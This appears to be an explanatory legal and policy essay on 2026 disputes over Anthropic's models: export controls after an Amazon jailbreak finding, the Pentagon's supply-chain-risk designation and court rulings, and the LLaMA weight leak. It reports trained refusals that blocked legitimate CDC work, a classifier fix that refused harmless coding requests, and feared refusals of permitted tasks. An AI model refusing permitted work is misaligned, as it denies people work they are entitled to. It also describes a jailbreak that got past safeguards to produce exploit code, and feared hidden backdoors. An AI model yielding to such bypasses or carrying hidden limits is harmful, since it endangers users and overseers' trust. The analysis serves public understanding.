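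It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. A Fable user never receives the weights. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring such access under export control, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

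Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipated that Commerce would argue that access amounts to releasing the model, because a rival could use Fable's answers for distillation. The essay replies that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

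Rozenshtein also considered whether some of the models' answers might be controlled technology, such as information needed to build equipment for cyberattacks. But Lutnick had put the licence requirement on the models, not on particular answers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

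Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The court therefore did not rule on the government's reading of its powers in that case.

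### The Amazon report

Amazon's researchers were testing Fable when they found prompts that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government learned of the finding when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

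Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and supplied much of its computing power, so Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown. That makes the report hard to explain as an attempt to damage a competitor. Jassy may not have expected export controls to follow. He told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's.

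David Sacks, a White House adviser and Trump's former "AI czar", gave the administration's side in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarised. He said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's full cyber capabilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed the control after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass to a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. An administration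 official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, which would explain why only Anthropic got a letter.

Officials may have had further reasons for the order. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Herrera and Nolan cited Washington Post reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos, but Anthropic replied that officials had not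 raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If officials already distrusted Anthropic's vetting, they had less reason to accept its assurance that the jailbreak was minor.

Others suspected that a grudge was behind the order. The Pentagon had excluded Claude from its work earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Sacks denied that the disputes were connected.

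Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was real but trivial. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It then ran the same tasks on other models, and those that found the same vulnerabilities included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them reproduced it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

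If weaker models can produce the same results, those results gave attackers almost nothing new. But officials also worried about what else the technique might unlock, and a retest on the same few vulnerabilities cannot show whether it would have worked on harder ones. Anthropic maintained that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That would be awkward for the government, because Kessler had pointed to CAISI when lawmakers asked who in the department assesses such risks. However, strong safeguards can still have a gap, and both the retest and the report of CAISI's opinion come from Anthropic, which wanted access to its product restored.

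### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique and does not measure how well Fable would resist a new one.

The fix also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, when they happened to look like security work. Anthropic's classifiers block dangerous and ambiguous requests, plus some that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. With a wide margin, someone who slightly evades the classifier may get help with something weaker tools can already do, but not reach the capabilities Anthropic most wants to block. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as this kind of evasion.

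Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that developers and governments could agree on which findings need an urgent response. Anthropic published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
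| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One technique works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack | It works within a try or two, with little skill |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It is already public |

Reviewers add the scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. They may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before any other tool could would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

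By that reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's retest is correct. Sacks would be unlikely to accept that score, because his complaint was that a barrier had failed, regardless of what the testers found behind it. Reviewers could raise the level to account for this, but the draft leaves that to their judgment. The companies writing the scale also sell or host the models it would grade.

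In the last part of the settlement, Anthropic promised government partners early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic called for regulation that would apply the same rules to every frontier developer.

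In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" (quoted in Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026), but it was unclear at the time what the company had been required to do. His letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for deemed exports too (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when some domestic and international members of Project Glasswing would get Mythos back.

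### A voluntary framework and a compulsory tool

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review system for advanced models. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he had been due to sign an earlier, more extensive draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the system. The NSA's director would decide whether a model's cyber capabilities made it a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials. The order also directed agencies to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities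 and distributing patches. Anthropic agreed in the settlement to take part in the clearinghouse.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, the framework cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing of new models. The letter to Anthropic did not formally break this promise, because the clause limits only what that section authorizes and Lutnick relied on export law. But in practice, before the voluntary system was due to be ready, Anthropic had to get a licence for two models or withdraw them.

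The episode soon affected other developers. On 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the US government had approved. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the executive order's pathway. Participation is still formally voluntary, but a developer that declines has reason to fear receiving a similar letter.

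BIS issued a more general rule in November, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also formally removed a Biden-era control on the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule addresses remote access to chips, so it doesn't settle whether access to a hosted model is an export.

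Representative Ted Lieu, one of the four signatories of the June letter, co-introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece opposing the bill, described it as responding mainly to the danger that AI systems "go rogue". The June dispute, however, was about human misuse.

### Should a government be able to cut off a model?

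Supporters of a state veto can point to its speed. A law that takes two years to pass does not help if attackers can access a dangerous capability today, and a developer that earns money from the model may be slow to withdraw it. The government forced a shutdown within about five hours of its letter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and fixed it or paused access. The pressure produced a fix and testing commitments within three weeks.

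Another argument for the order is that elected officials have a better claim than a company to make decisions that affect a whole country's security. Anthropic had been choosing largely on its own terms who could use one of the most capable hacking tools in existence. Officials may also have intelligence that a company lacks. Anthropic accepts much of this. Earlier in June, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds that it poses unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

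The June order came with few such protections. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the order, though they might have had to approve an ordinary licence decision. Liccardo and his colleagues had to ask what evidence Commerce had used, whether it had tested other models by the same standard and who could restore access. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Urgency can justify acting before a full review, but it doesn't explain why the government couldn't publish its reasons and criteria in the following days.

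Anthropic warned that the order's standard, banning any model with a narrow jailbreak, would halt new releases across the industry because no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. The order also hurt defenders, since Glasswing members lost access to Mythos along with everyone else. Attackers lost little by comparison if weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers made Fable do.

A regulator with more precise tools could have ordered Anthropic to fix the classifier by a deadline, or to send every cybersecurity request to an older model in the meantime. Rasser (2026) argued for proportionate remedies like these, and for a standard process for evaluating risks, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. An order to reroute cybersecurity requests would have let the insurer in Ohio keep getting its claims summaries while Anthropic repaired the safeguards.

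Foreign customers had the least say. Because Anthropic already blocked access from China, much of the order's additional effect fell on people in allied countries. The first organizations to get Mythos back were all American. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, with Trump present, Amodei reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. The order angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations.

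Some companies saw a sales opportunity. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models, as Lawfare reported. A government or hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept using it through June, though it would probably have been less capable than Fable. Lifting the controls restored service for foreign customers that still prefer the hosted model, but they could lose it again because BIS can send another letter without notice.

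## A supplier's limits treated as possible sabotage: Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 3 March 2026, three months before the export-control order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk to national security. Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon that it would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The phrase "supply chain risk" usually brings to mind a hostile supplier, such as a foreign manufacturer that hides a listening device in a router. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the government may treat limits like Anthropic's as a supply chain risk, partly because they applied different statutes.

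### How the dispute arose

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into work across its operations. Neither side disputed these facts in court, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

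Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

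Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

A military operation added to the mistrust because an Anthropic executive had raised Claude's use in it with a company that supplies software to the Pentagon. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael objected that Anthropic was questioning a use its contract clearly permitted. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic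 did not object to the use, and the government does not dispute that he said this.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

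Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on X that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Two formal designations followed on 3 March, each under a different statute, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

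### What a supplier can do to a deployed model

Anthropic can limit the use of Claude through contracts, which bind the customer legally but do not change the software, and through technical means. Most of the technical means require Anthropic to host the model, but Anthropic does not run Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems. It supplies the model to the department or a main contractor, which is closer to handing over a copy than to providing hosted access.

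| Method | Ordinary hosted Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse | Yes | Yes, but only before delivery |
| Filter or block requests | Yes | No. A monitor records risk scores, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Read requests to check for misuse | Yes | No |
| Change the model in service | Yes | No. Anthropic can offer a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before use |
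| Shut the model off | Yes | No. Anthropic can only stop supplying new models and support |

The right-hand column comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. In June Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos for everyone within hours, but it could not do the same to a model already running on a classified network. The Pentagon could run, monitor and withdraw that model. Anthropic could still influence only whether there would be a next model and how it would behave.

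The government had at first claimed that Anthropic had much greater power over Claude. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Nothing in the government's record explained how Anthropic would reach a deployed model. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its new argument, as Anthropic described it in a brief quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, was that the company might secretly train limits into a future model before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

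That is technically possible. Testers can try only a sample of the situations a model will meet, so they could miss a refusal that appears only in rare conditions. But the government's record contained no discussion of the Pentagon's testing, no explanation of why that testing would be inadequate, and no example of Anthropic hiding a limit in Claude Gov.

The government had examples of unwanted refusals. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained refusals can stop legitimate government work, but it provides little evidence about deliberate interference.

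Michael also claimed that Anthropic had sought an approval role in military operations. He later explained that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. In the order, Lin treats this as an offer to relax the policy and finds no evidence that Anthropic sought any wider role. Even so, a commander would have reason to dislike having to phone a supplier during an attack.

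### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier from sensitive technology purchases. Section 3252 of Title 10 applies to the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command forces. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal agencies. The definitions look similar, but a few words differ:

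| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Commit sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Commit sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect on the system or product | Surveillance, denial, disruption or other degradation | Surveillance, denial, disruption or other manipulation |
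| Steps before exclusion | Consult officials and notify Congress | Notify the supplier and let it respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law allowed the boycott Hegseth had announced on X. At a hearing in California, the government's lawyer accepted that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the purchasing decisions the statute covers, according to notes published by Lawfare.

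The government had rarely used either power. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, noted in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the government had never publicly designated a company under Section 3252. The courts therefore had little precedent for applying these laws to an American company that disclosed its limits.

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the 2018 act sends challenges under Section 4713 straight to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. Its challenges to the other designation, to Trump's ban and to Hegseth's boycott went before District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* pointed out that neither court was reviewing the other's decision.

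### Judge Lin's ruling against the government

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under Section 3252, which requires a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic's open, good-faith insistence on limits in its contract did not amount to such a risk. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors, and its record did not list the less intrusive measures it had considered.

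Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To win, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the punishment and that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

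Much of Lin's evidence came from the government. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" when he announced the boycott. The two prohibitions had been in place throughout the Pentagon's work with Anthropic, but the department had not called them a security risk until the dispute became public.

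The government replied that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term would have led to the same designation even if the company had kept quiet. Lin rejected this partly because the government had itself argued in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. She inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. This inference may go too far, because accepting the terms might have restored some of the Pentagon's trust. Lin's other evidence was stronger, especially the continuing contract talks and the government's discussions with Anthropic about Mythos.

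The government's discussions with Anthropic were hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. In April Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would seek help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by punishing it without first giving it a chance to respond. The government won on a separate claim about the president's powers and on claims against some agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. Her ruling stopped the government from using the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott to punish Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

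### The appeals court's ruling for the government

The same three appeals judges heard Anthropic's other case from April onwards. They first refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, without deciding whether it was lawful. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

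The outcome depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word should take its meaning from "sabotage" and "maliciously", which precede it in the definition. The majority read it more broadly, as to "arrange, operate, or control", according to the court filing quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" in training Claude to refuse certain tasks, but held that it was still manipulating the product.

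The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave three factual reasons for the Pentagon's concern. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce contract terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

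This seems to contradict the evidence before Lin that the Pentagon's usage policy was only a contractual limit, which Anthropic could not enforce technologically. Both can be true if they refer to different times. Anthropic cannot enforce the policy on a model the Pentagon is already running, but it could train a similar limit into the next one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) noted that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training and its theoretical ability to send updates, even though the government had abandoned its claim about post-deployment interference. Anthropic gave evidence that an update means delivering a whole new model, which the Pentagon can test or decline.

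The majority distinguished its case from Lin's by the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 concerns "an adversary", which suggests hostile conduct, while Section 4713 covers "any person" and has its own definition of risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the test is what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of its reasons.

The majority and Lin disagreed over free speech, and the wording does not explain why. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. Lin had attributed the measures before her mainly to Anthropic's public criticism. She was also reviewing the boycott and the government-wide ban, which were much harder to explain as ordinary contracting decisions than an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The majority held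 that prompt notice and a later chance to respond satisfied due process.

Henderson had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent she argued that Congress passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that the majority's reading leaves a contractor with this choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her warning applies outside AI too, because other contractors sell products with built-in limits.

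The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include technology companies, raised a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It warned that the decision widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, and had ignored evidence that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's speech about AI safety. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements to notify a supplier and let it respond. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's debates pointed to different threats from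 those covered by the majority's dictionary-based reading of the law. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors may still use Claude for other business, because Lin struck down the wider boycott.

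### Does an open limit create the same risk as a hidden one?

A disclosed limit can cause the same failure as a hidden one. If a missile-defence crew relied on Claude to sort radar signals and Claude refused to continue during an attack, the crew would be in danger whether Anthropic had disclosed the limit, concealed it or created it by accident. The majority was therefore right that good intentions do not make a system reliable.

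But treating both as manipulation ignores disclosure, the difference that matters most to a buyer. Before the attack, the Pentagon can plan only for limits it knows about. If it knows that Anthropic prohibits a use, it can keep Claude out of that system, test how the model behaves near the limit, or buy another model.

Limits can be openly stated and still be unclear. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not settle whether Claude may rank targets for an officer who has ten seconds to approve them. If Anthropic trained Claude to follow the ban, Claude might refuse a permitted task because the request didn't mention the officer. The CDC incident shows that a model's refusals can block legitimate work, and the dispute over the overseas operation shows that people can disagree about what a contract allows. These examples support the majority's concern about unexpected refusals more than they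 support the theory of secret sabotage.

The same concern applies to other suppliers. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so they also manipulate those models in the majority's sense of the word. Anthropic differed in refusing the Pentagon's contract term, and the majority took this as a reason to expect that Anthropic might enforce its position through training. Anthropic had the technical means and a motive, since it said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values. But a company planning to hide a limit could have accepted the contract and kept quiet. Anthropic's public refusal and its offer to help the Pentagon leave are at best weak evidence of such a plan.

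The requirement to consider less intrusive measures could keep the broad definition from covering every supplier. The Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic end, kept Claude out of weapons, or banned Claude in particular contracts. Hegseth found that no such measure was reasonably available, and the majority upheld his finding. He could argue that contractors had already built Claude into products across the department, so a piecemeal approach would be slow. But he also ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. That order makes it harder to believe that the danger was urgent, although removing Claude overnight might have disrupted operations.

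### A private check on military use

The government has a strong argument that elected leaders, and the officials who answer to them, should decide how the country fights. Soldiers need tools that work on command, and a company cannot know everything about an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court's majority raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, argued that a supplier embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

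An "all lawful uses" standard protects the public only as well as the law does. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has fallen behind AI, an agency could build detailed profiles of Americans by combining data it may lawfully collect, and a supplier's refusal would be one of the few obstacles. The supplier may also know more than its customer about where the model fails, and it has good reason to refuse a use it believes is unsafe, even if that use is legal.

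Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. In the case before Lin, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing AI's risks. Such discussion matters to the Pentagon too, because it depends on its suppliers to say when a model is unsafe for a task.

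A private check has serious weaknesses. Voters did not choose Amodei, and another chief executive might impose limits for worse reasons or impose none. A company's limits are also easy to get around. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, so one company's refusal could keep its model out of a use without preventing that use. Preventing it would require a law or the same limit adopted by every capable supplier. The Pentagon could also turn to an open-weight model, whose developer would have no say over its use after release.

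The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* argued that Anthropic was entitled to refuse a sale and the Pentagon was entitled to find another vendor and quietly move on. That would have respected the Pentagon's authority over military operations without making a company's stated limits a national security offence. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real concerns about reliability, but argued that Trump's and Hegseth's actions had serious legal problems. Under the appeals court's ruling, officials have a harsher option than changing vendors. A supplier that refuses a contract term now risks losing its customers' Pentagon work as well as its own. Anthropic estimated that this could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if all the original measures stood.

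## Leaked weights and the insider who decides alone: LLaMA and Miqu

Anthropic gave up the power to switch off Claude Gov when it delivered the model to a single government customer. Meta took a larger risk in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers around the world. Within about a week, anyone could download them. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral AI also lost control of a model when an employee of one of its customers leaked it. Both models are long obsolete, but the leaks show how little a developer can do once strangers have its weights.

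### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry could apply for the weights. Meta approved applicants case by case and prohibited commercial use. CyberScoop reported that on Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that the link quickly spread online. The link led to a torrent, which lets people who have part of a file share it with others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

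The programmer shawwn (2023) told The Verge that he had looked through the half-downloaded torrent and found the personal download link Meta had sent to the leaker, who had included it by mistake. He shared the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a cloud service with free downloads, and assumed that thousands of people got the model from there. He thought the leaker was an approved researcher rather than a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the leaker by checking the link against its records.

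Meta did not deny the leak. It acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", defended its release strategy and began sending takedown requests. Hugging Face flagged one copy, and its employee osanseviero posted a notice, *Legal issue(s)*, asking Meta and the uploader to discuss the matter in public. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent a copyright complaint to the code-sharing site GitHub. The complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), named shawwn's download script, and GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories containing the script and other people's copies of it. The takedown did not affect the torrent or the copies that people already had.

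### What people built on it

By then LLaMA was running on very cheap hardware. Willison noted on 14 March, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, that someone had it working on an old Pixel 5 phone, at about one second per token. The raw model was awkward to use because it only continued text, so a user had to write the beginning of an answer instead of asking a question.

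A group at Stanford University fixed this for less than $600. On 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) presented a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind the project, generating the examples with an OpenAI model cost under $500, and fine-tuning took three hours on eight rented chips and cost under $100. In a preliminary test judged by the five student authors, Alpaca performed about as well as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. On 30 March another team released Vicuna, a larger LLaMA derivative that cost about $300 to train. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claimed more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge, but its developers called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

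These prices leave out the cost of LLaMA itself, which Meta paid. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's authors, said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that much of Alpaca's performance probably came from LLaMA.

Some of this would have happened without the leak. Meta intended to approve academic groups like Stanford's, and the Alpaca team held back its own trained weights while it talked to Meta. The newsletter item *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's rules while bad actors used the leaked copy. The leak mattered most for people Meta would have turned down or never heard from, including hobbyists, companies and anyone planning to misuse the model.

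### The senators' complaint

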